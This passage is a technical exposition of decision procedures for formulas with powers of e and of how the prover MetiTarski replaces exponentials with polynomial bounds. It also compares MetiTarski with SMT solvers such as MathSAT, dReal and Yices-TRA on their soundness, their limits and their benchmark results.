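A suitable u exists whenever 10x − 20 − x² is positive, so we need an integer power x of e with

10x − 20 − x² ≥ 0.

Over the reals, this holds from 5 − √5 ≈ 2.764 to 5 + √5 ≈ 7.236. If such an interval contains any integer power of e, it contains one that is either the largest power not exceeding an endpoint or the power just before or after that. For both endpoints the largest such power is e, so we have to test only 1, e and e². The values of 10x − 20 − x² at these points are −11, about −0.21 and about −0.71, so the sentence is false. With powers of 2 instead of e it would be true, because the expression equals 4 at x = 4.

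### Bounding the exponents when there are more variables

If several powers are unknown, the endpoints for one of them depend on the others. For example, suppose ξ = 2 and an endpoint u satisfies u² = 3y, where y is also an unknown power of 2. Let x be the largest power of 2 that does not exceed u. Then x² ≤ 3y < 4x², so x² lies between 3y/4 and 3y. The only powers of 2 in that range are y and 2y, so the algorithm has to consider only two cases. If x² = y, the exponent of y is even, and the algorithm writes y = w² and x = w, where w is a new power of 2. If x² = 2y, the exponent of y is odd, and the algorithm writes y = 2w² and x = 2w. In both cases, w replaces x and y, which eliminates one unknown.

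Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti prove that this always works. A polynomial can have a root only if at least two of its terms have roughly the same size, and comparing two terms leaves finitely many possibilities for the exponent. After eliminating all the unknowns, the algorithm can trace the substitutions back to a finite set of exponents for the original variables. If the formula has a solution, it has one with exponents from this set.

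The root barrier limits how close to zero a coefficient can be, and therefore how large these exponents can become. For ξ = e, consider the equation (1000e − 2718)u = 1000y. The coefficient of u is only about 0.28, so u is roughly 3,500 times as large as y, and the nearest power below it is e⁸y. A coefficient closer to zero would push u further from y.

### What the algorithm costs

Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti prove the following upper bounds, which depend on ξ:

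| ξ | upper bound |
|---|---|
| natural number | nondeterministic exponential time |
| algebraic number | exponential space |
| e, π, e^π, or ln α for an algebraic α > 1 | triply exponential time |
| any other computable transcendental number | decidable, no general bound |

Exponential space means that the memory needed is at most exponential in the length of the formula. Nondeterministic exponential time means that the algorithm may guess a solution and then check it in exponential time.

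The bound for algebraic numbers relies on repeated squaring. The exponents can be so large that the resulting powers of ξ are too long to write out. But the equations x₁ = x₀², x₂ = x₁², and so on, with x₀ = ξ, define the powers ξ², ξ⁴, ξ⁸, …, and multiplying the xᵢ needed gives ξ raised to any exponent. This turns the final check into a question of polynomial arithmetic. The method does not work for e, because no formula of polynomial arithmetic can define a transcendental number.

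The theoretical limit on the exponents is enormous even in small cases. For the condition 10x − 20 − x² ≥ 0 with powers of 2, the general formula gives a limit with more than 10¹⁹ digits, although three candidates near each endpoint are enough. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti's paper gives pseudocode but no timings.

Choosing the right version of the algorithm requires knowing whether ξ is algebraic, and a program that computes the digits of ξ is not enough to determine this. For ξ = e + π, some version is correct, but nobody knows which, because nobody knows whether e + π is algebraic.

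### All quantifiers, with powers of two

Research on integer powers began with powers of 2 and with sentences that may also contain "for all", such as "for every x > 0 there is a power y of 2 with y ≤ x < 2y". Lou van den Dries proved in 1985 that all such sentences are decidable. Avigad and Yin (2006), in *Quantifier Elimination for the Reals with a Predicate for the Powers*, point out that this covers two earlier decidability theorems, Tarski's and Presburger's, the latter on the integers with addition.

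Van den Dries's proof gave no explicit procedure, so Avigad and Yin constructed one. Quantifier elimination requires additional symbols, including a function λ that rounds a positive number down to the nearest power of 2 and a symbol expressing that the exponent of a power of 2 is divisible by n. The procedure also works for any algebraic base greater than 1 in place of 2.

Its running time grows faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials. Removing even a single "there exists" can take time 2^(2^(2^…)), where the height of the tower is proportional to the length of the formula. A tower of five twos has 19,729 digits. The height grows because the procedure removes the unknown powers one at a time, and each time it calls a quantifier elimination procedure for polynomial arithmetic. Each call can make the formula exponentially longer, or worse, and the next call starts from that longer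 formula.

Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti need only one such call, at the beginning. When they eliminate a variable, the new formula has a solution exactly when the old one does, but the two may disagree for some values of the remaining variables. This weaker guarantee is enough for sentences that contain only "there exists", and it replaces the tower with at most three exponentials.

### Why two bases are too many

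Van den Dries also asked what happens when formulas can refer to the powers of two different numbers. If both numbers are powers of a common base, as 4 and 8 are, the formulas can be rewritten using only the powers of that base. For example, x is a power of 4 exactly when x = y² for some power y of 2. The question for independent bases such as 2 and 3 remained open for more than twenty years, until Hieronymi (2009) proved in *Defining the set of integers in expansions of the real field* that if log_α(β) is irrational, formulas with the powers of both α and β can define the integers. By the argument from Hilbert's tenth problem, no algorithm can then decide all sentences.

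The proof uses the fact that the fractions 2^m/3^n come arbitrarily close to every positive number. Hieronymi constructs a real number c for which a formula defines an infinite sequence of especially good approximations to c. From the error of the Nth approximation, another formula defines a number between N and N + 1/N. The gaps between successive numbers approach 1, and by a lemma of Chris Miller this is enough to define the integers exactly.

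Other additions of this kind have the same limit. Hieronymi, Walsberg and Xu (2018), in *Expansions of the real field by discrete subgroups of Glₙ(ℂ)*, show that adding an infinite discrete group of invertible complex matrices to polynomial arithmetic either has the same effect as adding the integer powers of a single real number, or makes the integers definable.

Hieronymi's theorem does not rule out an algorithm for two bases when all quantifiers are "there exists". Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti note that a known proof of undecidability needs three alternations between "for all" and "there exists". They leave open whether sentences that use only "there exists" are decidable for any pair of independent bases.

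## How does MetiTarski replace the exponential function by polynomials?

The theorem prover MetiTarski accepts formulas in which the exponential function can be applied to any variable, nested inside another exponential, or combined with sines and logarithms. It replaces all these functions with polynomial or rational bounds and then calls a solver for polynomial arithmetic.

Akbarpour and Paulson's *MetiTarski* (2010) gives the fullest description of the program. A retrospective with the same title (Paulson, 2022) traces the idea to Jeremy Avigad, who had a computer check a proof of the prime number theorem and spent a lot of time on trivial inequalities about logarithms. The first experiments used interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each function from the ranges of its inputs, but it was too crude.

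A bound on the sigmoid shows why:

σ(x) ≤ 1/2 + x/4 for every x ≥ 0.

The line on the right is the tangent to the sigmoid at x = 0. Both sides equal 1/2 there, and at x = 0.1 they differ by about 0.00002. On any interval that starts at 0, the ranges of the two sides overlap, so comparing ranges cannot prove the inequality.

### Negating the goal

MetiTarski assumes that the statement is false and looks for a contradiction. If the bound on the sigmoid fails, it fails at some particular number. The prover gives this number a name, say c, and records two facts:

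- c ≥ 0
- 1/(1 + e^(−c)) > 1/2 + c/4

MetiTarski stores every fact as a clause, a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative, called a literal, is an equation, an inequality or the negation of either. The two facts above are clauses with one literal each. A clause with no literals left is a contradiction and completes the proof.

The main rule of inference is resolution. From "P or A" and "not P or B" it derives "A or B", because P is either true or false. The prover applies this rule to the negated goal and to axioms, which it reads from files. For example, the bound 1 + x ≤ e^x takes the form

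y ≤ e^x or not y ≤ 1 + x.

Since 1 + x ≤ e^x, to prove y ≤ e^x it is enough to prove y ≤ 1 + x. Akbarpour and Paulson build this use of transitivity into every bound. They leave out the general law "if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c" because it would produce a huge number of useless clauses.

### Clearing denominators and isolating the exponential

Other axioms replace division by multiplication. One of them states that p/z ≤ y, or not p ≤ yz, or z ≤ 0. Resolving it with the second fact about c gives

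(1/2 + c/4)(1 + e^(−c)) < 1 or 1 + e^(−c) ≤ 0.

The second alternative is impossible because e^(−c) is never negative, and the prover can remove it with the axiom 0 ≤ e^x.

The prover then puts the remaining inequality into a normal form, so that it recognises different ways of writing the same polynomial. It moves everything to one side and writes the polynomial recursively, as

a₀ + x(a₁ + x(a₂ + …)).

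With several variables, the coefficients are themselves polynomials in the other variables. A special function counts as a variable too. Writing E for e^(−c) and multiplying by 4 gives

(c − 2) + E(c + 2) < 0.

To isolate E, the prover has to divide by c + 2, and the direction of the resulting inequality depends on the sign of c + 2. A special rule therefore creates separate clauses for the positive, negative and zero cases. Since c ≥ 0, only the positive case matters, which leaves

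e^(−c) < (2 − c)/(2 + c).

This is the negation of (2 + x)e^(−x) ≥ 2 − x, which is the original claim without its fraction.

Nested fractions would need many such steps, so the prover first combines them into a single fraction. For example, it rewrites (x/y)·1/(x + 1/x) as x²/(y(x² + 1)). It does all its arithmetic with exact rational numbers.

Every expression in the prover's logic must have a value, so Akbarpour and Paulson define x/0 as 0. This cannot affect the sigmoid, whose denominator is always positive, but it can affect the meaning of formulas whose denominators can be zero.

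### The bounds for e^x

The simplest lower bounds come from the Taylor series of e^x, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …. If we stop after an odd power, the polynomial is at most e^x for every real x, because by Taylor's theorem the error is a positive number times an even power of x. Akbarpour and Paulson's earlier paper, *MetiTarski* (2008), used the polynomials of degree 1, 3, 5 and 7.

These polynomials are accurate only near zero. At x = −4, the cubic is about −5.7, but e^(−4) is about 0.018. The axioms also include zero as a lower bound, because the other lower bounds are not enough to prove that e^x is positive.

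Upper bounds follow from e^x = 1/e^(−x). Dividing 1 by a positive lower bound for e^(−x) gives an upper bound for e^x. The cubic gives

e^x ≤ 6/(6 − 6x + 3x² − x³),

which holds until the denominator reaches zero, near x = 1.60. Every upper bound of this kind stops somewhere, because e^x eventually outgrows any fraction of polynomials.

Larger arguments require range reduction, which uses the identity e^x = (e^(x/k))^k. With k = 2, the prover only needs a bound for e^(x/2), and the range doubles. For lower bounds that may be negative, k has to be odd. The cubic is negative at −4, for example, and squaring its value there would give about 32 as a lower bound at x = −8, far above e^(−8). Cubing keeps the sign, so k = 3 works. With the degree-five Taylor polynomial, it gives a degree-15 lower bound that fits acceptably between −6 and 6.

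Akbarpour and Paulson took many of their first bounds from a library by Marc Daumas, David Lester and César Muñoz. The library chooses a suitable scaling for each number, which in effect gives infinitely many bounds. A resolution prover needs a short list of axioms, so MetiTarski has only a few fixed scalings. Proofs about numbers such as e^20 are therefore likely to fail, according to Akbarpour and Paulson's slides on *MetiTarski*.

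Continued fractions give better bounds for the same degree. Paulson learned of them from Annie Cuyt, an author of a handbook on the subject, after presenting the 2008 paper. The third bound in this family is

(120 + 60x + 12x² + x³)/(120 − 60x + 12x² − x³).

For x ≥ 0, the even-numbered bounds are lower bounds, and the odd-numbered ones are upper bounds until the denominator becomes zero. For x ≤ 0 it is the other way round. The table compares some upper bounds at x = 3, where e^x is about 20.0855.

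| upper bound for e^x | holds for | value at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2304/(48 − 24x + 6x² − x³)² (Taylor, k = 2) | x ≤ 3.19 | 256 |
| 384⁴/(384 − 96x + 12x² − x³)⁴ (Taylor, k = 4) | x ≤ 6.36 | 22.2 |
| third continued-fraction bound | 0 ≤ x ≤ 4.64 | 20.7 |
| fifth continued-fraction bound | 0 ≤ x ≤ 7.293 | 20.0860 |
| seventh continued-fraction bound | 0 ≤ x ≤ 9.943 | 20.0855 |

MetiTarski keeps its most accurate bounds in separate files, because every extra axiom gives the prover more steps to try. Crude bounds are useful too. Paulson notes in *MetiTarski: Past and Future* (2012) that linear bounds help when one function is inside another.

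In MetiTarski, the better form for a sigmoid neuron is 1/(1 + e^(−x)) for positive inputs and e^x/(e^x + 1) for negative ones, because the argument of the exponential is then never positive. MetiTarski has both upper and lower bounds that hold for all such arguments, whereas its upper bounds for positive arguments all stop holding before the argument reaches 10.

### Completing the proof for the sigmoid

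We had reached e^(−c) < (2 − c)/(2 + c). The prover can now replace e^(−c) by any of its lower bounds, because a smaller number is also less than the right-hand side. With the cubic Taylor polynomial this gives

1 − c + c²/2 − c³/6 < (2 − c)/(2 + c).

Multiplying by 2 + c and collecting terms gives c³(1 − c)/6 < 0. Since c ≥ 0, this means c > 1. The cubic is therefore enough to prove the original claim for x between 0 and 1, but not for larger x.

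The polynomial of degree five leaves

c³(20 − 10c + 3c² − c³)/120 < 0.

The expression in brackets decreases as c grows, and it still equals 4 at c = 2. Any counterexample must therefore be larger than 2. (The bracket reaches zero near 2.36, so a higher degree would be needed to go much further with Taylor polynomials alone.)

Replacing e^(−c) by zero leaves 0 < (2 − c)/(2 + c), so c < 2. This step amounts to using σ(x) ≤ 1, since the line 1/2 + x/4 reaches 1 at x = 2. But c cannot be both larger and smaller than 2, so the assumption was false and the bound holds for every x ≥ 0.

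MetiTarski collects consequences of the different bounds until the polynomial solver finds that they contradict each other. It does not follow a plan such as splitting the half-line at 2 and proving each part separately, as a person probably would. It may take the steps in a different order from the one given here.

The third continued-fraction bound makes the split unnecessary. For c ≥ 0 it gives

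e^(−c) ≥ (120 − 60c + 12c² − c³)/(120 + 60c + 12c² + c³).

Substituting this and clearing both denominators leaves 20c³ < 0, which is impossible for c ≥ 0, so one bound is enough to prove the whole claim.

### How the polynomial solver shortens clauses

The prover uses the solver throughout the search. Whenever a new clause contains a polynomial inequality about constants such as c, the solver checks whether the inequality is consistent with all known polynomial facts and the negations of the clause's other polynomial literals. If no real numbers satisfy all of these together, the prover deletes the inequality from the clause.

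Suppose the clause is "c² > 2 or c > 3". The solver determines that no number c satisfies both c > 3 and c² ≤ 2, so the prover shortens the clause to c² > 2. In the sigmoid proof, the final clause has the single literal 2 − c > 0. This literal contradicts the known facts, so the prover deletes it, leaving the empty clause.

The prover also uses the solver to discard clauses that add nothing. If it already has c² > 4, it can drop "c < −1 or c > 2". Otherwise such clauses would pile up and slow every later call to the solver.

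### The order of the search

MetiTarski is a modified version of Metis, Joe Hurd's resolution prover. It divides the clauses into a waiting set and an active set. In each round it moves one clause from the waiting set to the active set, combines it with every active clause, simplifies the results and adds the useful ones to the waiting set.

Most possible combinations lead nowhere, so two choices largely determine whether the search succeeds:

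- The next clause to process is usually a simple one. In the 2010 settings, each special function adds 100 to a clause's measure of complexity, each division 40, and each addition, subtraction or multiplication only 7. Long polynomials therefore cost little.
- Within a clause, the prover works on the most complex literal first, which should be one with a special function. The usual ordering of literals counts how often variables occur, and this would make 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 more complex than e^x. Akbarpour and Paulson changed the count so that a variable inside a special function weighs more.

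Long clauses are another difficulty because the prover favours short ones. *Case Splitting in an Automatic Theorem Prover for Real-Valued Special Functions* (Bridge and Paulson, 2012) therefore adds case splitting. Given "C or D", the prover first assumes C and searches for a contradiction. If it finds one that depends on C, it goes back and tries D. It splits a clause only if both parts contain special functions, because the solver can handle the purely polynomial parts.

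### QEPCAD, Mathematica and Z3

Any solver for polynomial arithmetic could answer these questions, but the choice of solver affects MetiTarski's speed and how many variables it can handle. The first version used a simple procedure that could not handle polynomials of degree above about six, which ruled out the accurate bounds. Akbarpour and Paulson then switched to QEPCAD, an implementation of CAD that easily handles bounds of degree 12.

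Since version 2.0, from May 2012, users have been able to choose between three solvers:

- QEPCAD is free and fast with one or two variables, but almost unusable with more than three.
- Mathematica can handle problems in up to five variables.
- Z3, with nlsat, has sometimes managed nine variables.

The larger numbers do not make QEPCAD obsolete. Paulson (2013), in *MetiTarski's Menagerie of Cooperating Systems*, reports that it performs best in many situations.

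Most calls to the solver do not help the proof. *Real Algebraic Strategies for MetiTarski Proofs* (Passmore, Paulson and de Moura, 2012) examines the search for a proof that at least one of sin x, sin(x + 4) and cos x is positive whenever −8 < x < 5. The prover called the solver 2,776 times. In 2,221 of these calls the inequalities had a solution, so there was no contradiction and the prover could delete nothing.

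Passmore and colleagues found a fast way to recognise such cases. When the solver finds a solution, the prover stores it and tries it on later problems before calling the solver again. In this example, 37 stored solutions settled 2,172 of the 2,221 cases. They also switched off a step in which Z3 factors polynomials in one variable, because most of the polynomials that MetiTarski produces cannot be factored.

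MetiTarski normally sends its solver only polynomials. Mathematica, though, can solve many inequalities with special functions by itself. MetiTarski 2.1 (2013) added options that pass such functions to Mathematica unchanged, according to the University of Cambridge's *Release Notes* (2014).

### What a finished proof contains

When the search succeeds, MetiTarski prints a proof in TSTP, a standard format that other programs can read. The proof lists the clauses that led to the contradiction and shows how each one follows from earlier clauses. For the example with sines and cosines, the proof has 600 steps and fills 12,453 lines. Every step is a resolution, a substitution, an arithmetic simplification or a call to the polynomial solver.

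Only 62 of the 600 steps are solver calls, but these are the hardest to check, because the proof gives only their results. A second program can check the other steps more easily, by repeating a resolution or by expanding two polynomials and comparing them. The prover rewrites its case splits as ordinary resolution steps before printing the proof, so a checker does not need to handle backtracking.

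Bridge and Paulson wrote in 2012 that no independent checker existed for these proofs. They examined many by hand, but checking every step of a 60-page proof was impractical.

One plan was to rebuild MetiTarski's proofs in Isabelle, a proof assistant whose small trusted core checks every step. Isabelle already contains a copy of Metis for the logical steps. For the solver calls, *Deciding Univariate Polynomial Problems Using Untrusted Certificates in Isabelle/HOL* (2015) proposes that an outside program do the difficult computation and supply a certificate, which is data Isabelle can use to check the result. This method covers polynomials in one variable. Paulson wrote in 2022 that fully connecting MetiTarski to Isabelle would still take an enormous amount of work, for unclear benefit.

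Two other proof tools, PVS and KeYmaera, call MetiTarski and trust its answers without checking the proofs.

### Checking the bounds in Isabelle

A wrong bound can make the prover accept a false statement, and MetiTarski's files have contained several. The release notes record serious errors in the upper bounds for exp, corrected in December 2008. Another error, discovered in September 2010, was that one file listed the logarithm's upper bounds as lower bounds too. A separate programming error, corrected in 2011, had led to a "proof" of one false theorem.

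*Real-Valued Special Functions* (Paulson, 2014) proves in Isabelle that the bounds are correct. Its 2026 version covers every bound in MetiTarski's three axiom files for exp.

The proofs mostly follow the same pattern: take the difference between the function and its bound, find a point where it is zero, and determine the sign of its derivative. For the third continued-fraction bound, let N(x) = x³ + 12x² + 60x + 120, so that the bound is R(x) = N(x)/N(−x). Paulson compares logarithms. The function ln R(x) − x is zero at x = 0, and its derivative is

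x⁶/(N(x)N(−x)).

This is never negative as long as N(x) and N(−x) are both positive. Between about −4.64 and 0, ln R(x) is therefore at most x, so R(x) is at most e^x. For smaller x, N(x) is negative, so R(x) is negative and therefore below e^x. This proves the bound that settled the sigmoid example in one step.

### Sound but incomplete

The method is sound (it proves only true statements), provided that the axioms, the program and the polynomial solver are correct. Every bound holds throughout its stated range, and each rule derives only consequences of formulas the prover already has, so if the negated goal leads to a contradiction, the goal must be true. The accuracy of the bounds affects only whether the prover finds a proof.

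It is incomplete because some true statements have no proof from the axioms. The inequality e^(x − 1) ≥ x is easy, since the bound 1 + x turns it into x ≥ x. Multiplying both sides by e gives

e^x ≥ e·x,

which is equally true, but the bounds cannot prove it. To see why, imagine a function that equals e^x everywhere except at x = 1, where its value is slightly larger than e. None of the bounds is exact at 1, because they have rational coefficients and e is irrational. There are only finitely many of them, so a small enough change violates none. For the altered function, however, the inequality fails just to the right of 1, where e^x and e·x are almost equal. A statement that is false for a function satisfying all the axioms cannot follow from them, however long the search runs.

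Adding the law e^(x + y) = e^x·e^y would connect the two versions, but Akbarpour and Paulson warn in their slides that such laws greatly increase the number of steps to try. More accurate bounds would not help, because they would also be inexact at 1.

MetiTarski cannot prove equations between different special functions, for a similar reason. Splitting f(x) = g(x) into two inequalities does not help, because replacing f by something larger and g by something smaller destroys the equality. Bounds can show at most that f and g differ by less than some small number.

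The University of Cambridge's *The MetiTarski Theorem Prover* gives a more general reason. The program accepts an undecidable class of inequalities, including some with the sine function, so no prover could be complete for that class. Undecidability is not known for formulas with only polynomials and e^x, but the example e^x ≥ e·x shows that the fixed list of bounds is already an obstacle there.

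The search strategy can also miss proofs that exist. Akbarpour and Paulson chose their rules by experiment and accepted this limitation, arguing that "proving something is better than proving nothing".

A failed search therefore does not show that a statement is false. For example, the claim that e^x ≥ 3x for all x is false at x = 1, but MetiTarski would not report this. It would either run forever or stop without a proof. When early versions stopped without a proof, they reported "CounterSatisfiable", the standard label for a conjecture that has a counterexample. Since version 1.4, from May 2010, MetiTarski has reported "GaveUp" instead.

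## What has polynomial bounding proved, and where does it stop?

*Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2018) compared MetiTarski with other solvers on 681 inequalities from MetiTarski's own problem collection. MetiTarski proved 530 of them (78%), with a limit of 1,000 seconds and 6 gigabytes of memory per problem. Two solvers that work differently, dReal and MathSAT, proved 285 and 210.

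The collection favours MetiTarski. Akbarpour and Paulson began without a particular application, so they assembled their own problems, at first mostly from mathematical reference books and later from engineering. By 2012 they had nearly 900, and Passmore and colleagues tuned the polynomial solver by studying about 800 of them. MathSAT was also at a disadvantage because it handles only the exponential function and the sine directly. Cimatti and colleagues had to rewrite logarithms, arctangents and other functions in terms of these two.

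### Control systems, cars and circuits

The engineering problems include hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches, as a thermostat does. *Applications of MetiTarski in the Verification of Control and Hybrid Systems* (Akbarpour and Paulson, 2009) lists running times for 41 proofs about control and hybrid systems. MetiTarski found 31 of them in less than a second, and the slowest took 67.9 seconds.

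One problem concerns a car with automatic cruise control that follows another car. The computer algebra system Maple solves the differential equations and gives the gap between the cars at time t as

12 − 14.2e^(−0.318t) + e^(−1.34t)(3.24 cos(1.16t) − 0.154 sin(1.16t)).

MetiTarski proved in 5.1 seconds that this expression is always positive. Its value starts at about 1 and approaches 12, so it stays well above zero. But the decimals are rounded (the exact exponents come from the roots of s³ + 3s² + 4s + 1), and the proof applies only to the rounded formula. A complete safety proof would also have to bound the rounding error.

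Another group of problems concerns whether a controller keeps an inverted pendulum stable. The controller passes the test if a certain curve stays outside a hexagon. It passes with a 0.2 kg pendulum and fails with a 0.17 kg one, but both curves run too close to the hexagon's edge to tell from a plot. To prove the failure, Akbarpour and Paulson used Maple to find a point where the curve enters the hexagon, and MetiTarski proved the inequalities at that point. MetiTarski can therefore confirm a counterexample found by other means. Maple also found the curve's inflection points, which reduced claims about whole intervals to claims about a few points. MetiTarski's proofs do not cover that step.

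The University of Cambridge lists two papers on analogue circuits, from 2009 and 2010, and a 2022 paper on algorithms that compute functions in fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic. For the circuit work, *MetiTarski: Past and Future* mentions only "a few simple experiments".

Air traffic control is another application. Paulson reports in *Automated Theorem Proving For Special Functions* that MetiTarski is much faster than the existing automation in the proof assistant PVS. Because PVS accepts MetiTarski's answers without checking them, the developers who connected the two suggest using MetiTarski while working out a proof and slower but fully checked methods for the final version.

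According to Akbarpour and Paulson, engineering inequalities often have wide margins, so crude bounds are enough. Some of the mathematical problems need extremely accurate bounds.

### Where the time goes

A wide margin does not help much if there are many variables. In one problem, two aircraft fly along curved paths for up to 10 units of time, and the task is to prove that the squared distance between them stays above 2. Their initial positions and velocities may vary within given limits, which makes nine variables including time. MetiTarski took 924 seconds, six of them on the resolution search and the rest in the polynomial solver Z3.

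Yet we can prove the claim by hand in a few lines. The aircraft start more than 19 units apart in one direction, and their motion can reduce that separation by at most about 0.5, so the squared distance is always above 340.

The example with sines and cosines, where most solver calls did not help the proof, was no exception. For ten typical problems, Passmore and colleagues found that between 56% and 87% of the calls were wasted in this way. These calls took between 37% and 84% of the solver's time. Testing stored solutions first, as described earlier, would have settled at least half of them in nine of the ten problems. It settled only 4 out of 934 in the tenth, which involves π:

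2|sin x| + |sin 2x| ≤ 9/π for x between −π and π.

Passmore and colleagues switched off a factoring step that had typically taken 40% to 90% of Z3's time on calls with one variable. Each call lasts only a fraction of a second, but one proof search may make thousands of them.

### Where the method fails

MetiTarski's bounds cannot prove an inequality whose two sides are equal at a point where none of the bounds is exact. One example is e^x ≥ e·x, where the sides are equal at x = 1. If there is any margin between the two sides, the bounds may be accurate enough to prove the inequality. One of Akbarpour and Paulson's bounds for e^x is accurate to about 10⁻¹² between −2 and 0.

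Polynomial bounding can fail for large arguments even when the inequality holds by a wide margin. For example, e^x ≤ 200,000 holds for all x between 0 and 12, since e^12 is only about 163,000. But MetiTarski's upper bounds for e^x stop being valid before x reaches 10, so they cannot be used to prove this inequality.

Nested functions reach this limit sooner. In e^(e^x), the argument of the outer exponential passes 9.94, where the last upper bound ends, once x exceeds 2.3. Substituting one bound into another also multiplies their degrees, so two bounds of degree 3 give degree 9, and two of degree 7 give degree 49. A linear bound for the inner function keeps the degree down but is less accurate. MetiTarski can select its files of bounds automatically, but it solves some problems only if the user selects the files.

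The number of variables is usually the most serious limit. Paulson wrote in 2014 that problems with more than four or five variables are typically infeasible, and that a system's unknown parameters also count as variables. Cimatti and colleagues also used 887 problems from bounded model checking, which checks whether a system can reach a bad state within a fixed number of steps. MetiTarski could not handle these problems, which contain tens of real variables and also true-or-false variables.

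### Adding bounds on demand

MetiTarski's last release, version 2.4, came out on 21 October 2014. The idea of replacing e^x with simpler bounds continued in SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which look for values of the variables that make a formula true. To prove a property, one uses the solver to search for a counterexample, and a result of "unsatisfiable" means that none exists.

MathSAT and another SMT solver, cvc5, use incremental linearization. They start with almost no information about e^x and add straight-line bounds only where they need them. Suppose we ask whether there is an x between 0 and 1 with

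e^x > 1 + 2x.

The solver replaces e^x by an unknown E and looks for a solution in linear arithmetic. It might find x = 1/2 and E = 3. The Taylor series shows that e^(1/2) is less than 1.65, so this value of E is too large. Since the graph of e^x curves upwards, a line segment between two points on or above the graph lies above the graph between them. The solver can then add the segments from (0, 1) to (1/2, 1.65) and from there to (1, 2.72) as upper bounds for E. At x = 0, 1/2 and 1 these bounds are 1, 1.65 and 2.72, while 1 + 2x is 1, 2 and 3. So E cannot exceed 1 + 2x, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

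If the proposed E is too small, the solver adds a tangent line as a lower bound instead. It handles products of variables similarly, so it never needs a procedure for polynomial arithmetic.

This removes the fixed limit on the range, because the solver can use as many Taylor series terms as it needs. At x = 12, the upper bound that Cimatti and colleagues use requires at least 30 terms. The solver still cannot decide exact ties at x = 1, for the same reason that MetiTarski cannot.

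Unlike MetiTarski, MathSAT can also prove that a solution exists. It takes rational values for the variables from its linear solver, encloses each exponential in a small interval and checks that the formula holds for every number in that interval. For 3x > e^x, it can use x = 1, because e < 2.72 < 3. It cannot do the same for 3x = e^x, because both solutions are transcendental and the linear solver produces only rational numbers.

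Of the 887 model-checking problems, MathSAT proved 553 unsatisfiable and 72 satisfiable, while dReal proved 392 unsatisfiable. MathSAT did best on problems with many variables and a complicated logical structure, and MetiTarski on short, difficult inequalities.

### Answers up to a tolerance

dReal divides the space of possible values into boxes. For each box, it uses interval arithmetic to compute a range for every expression in the formula. It discards the box if these ranges rule out a solution and otherwise splits it into smaller ones. If no boxes are left, the formula is unsatisfiable, and this answer is exact.

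The other possible answer is "δ-satisfiable", where δ is a small positive number that the user chooses. It means that relaxing every condition by δ gives a formula that has a solution. For example, f(x) = 0 becomes −δ ≤ f(x) ≤ δ, and f(x) < 0 becomes f(x) < δ. The original formula may or may not have a solution.

With this tolerance, the search of a bounded region always ends if the arithmetic is precise enough. Suppose a box is so small that the computed range for f is narrower than δ. If the whole range is positive, f(x) < 0 fails everywhere in the box. Otherwise the lower end of the range is at or below zero, so the upper end is below δ and the relaxed condition holds.

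For example, the condition e^x < 2.718281828x has no solution, but it fails so narrowly that "δ-satisfiable" is a permitted answer even with δ = 10⁻⁹.

In the 2018 comparison, dReal returned an answer of this kind for 316 of the 681 MetiTarski problems, although none of them has a counterexample. Cimatti and colleagues note that dReal often also printed a warning that it had reached the limit of its numerical precision, so some of these answers may be wrong even for the relaxed formula.

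### Certificates for solutions

Lipparini and Ratschan (2023), in *Satisfiability of Non-Linear Transcendental Arithmetic as a Certificate Search Problem*, prove that solutions exist even when nobody can write them down exactly. For one equation with one unknown, a sign change is enough to prove that a solution exists, as in root isolation.

For n equations with n unknowns, they use the topological degree. This is an integer that a program can compute from the behaviour of the functions on the boundary of a box. If it is not zero, the equations have a common solution inside the box. The method has three steps:

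- A numerical optimiser looks for points that almost satisfy the formula.
- If there are more unknowns than equations, the program fixes some of them at their approximate values.
- It builds a small box around the remaining values, computes the degree, and uses interval arithmetic to check that all inequalities hold throughout the box.

A certificate consists of the fixed values, the box, and a note of which alternative to use wherever the formula contains "or". A separate program can check the certificate without repeating the search. Half of the checks took at most 0.1% of the time needed to find the certificate.

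The best version of the program ugotNL proved 427 of 1,931 problems satisfiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Of these, 334 had not been settled by any other solver. The problems came from dReal's collection and from model checking. MetiTarski's problems would be useless for this test because their negations have no solutions.

The method works only for solutions that survive small changes to the formula. The equation e^x = 1 + x has the solution x = 0, but e^x = 1 + x − ε has none for any ε > 0. Since e^x − 1 − x is positive on both sides of 0, its degree is zero and the method has no certificate for the solution. The exact procedure for one exponentiated variable handles this case by substituting x = 0.

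### Polynomial bounds return in 2026

*MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (Gallego-Hernández, Lipparini and Mansutti, 2026) combines polynomial bounds like MetiTarski's with refinement on demand. Its solver, Yices-TRA, extends the SMT solver Yices2. It replaces each exponential with a new variable and uses a CAD-based procedure to propose values. If interval arithmetic shows that a proposed value is wrong, the solver adds polynomial or rational bounds that exclude it.

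These bounds can be centred at any integer c. With c = 0 and degree 3, the upper bound is MetiTarski's third continued-fraction bound. For other centres, the solver treats e as an additional variable confined to a small interval. The degree-1 lower bound is then e^c(1 + x − c), which is e·x when c = 1. These bounds can therefore prove e^x ≥ e·x, which MetiTarski's cannot. Whether the solver adds the bound needed for this proof depends on the values it tries.

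Yices-TRA has two modes. In the first, δ is fixed and the program may return "δ-satisfiable", but it relaxes only conditions that contain e^x or another transcendental function. In the second, it retries with smaller and smaller δ, so it returns only exact answers but may run forever. The table compares the answers of all these programs, assuming the programs have no bugs.

| program | "unsatisfiable" (property proved) | "satisfiable" (counterexample exists) | other outcomes |
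|---|---|---|---|
| MetiTarski | exact | never returned | gives up or runs on |
| MathSAT, cvc5 | exact | exact | no answer |
| dReal | exact | never returned | δ-satisfiable |
| ugotNL | never returned | exact, with certificate | unknown |
| Yices-TRA | exact | exact | δ-satisfiable (fixed δ only) or no answer |

Gallego-Hernández and colleagues tested four of these solvers on 2,512 problems, again with 1,000 seconds each. Cimatti and colleagues had used the same set, which includes the 681 problems from MetiTarski. With δ = 10⁻³, Yices-TRA proved 954 problems unsatisfiable and 101 satisfiable, and returned "δ-satisfiable" for 230. Its exact mode settled 17 of those 230. MathSAT proved 910 problems unsatisfiable, and dReal proved 643 unsatisfiable. Yices-TRA gave exact answers to 218 problems that MathSAT, cvc5 and dReal all left open.

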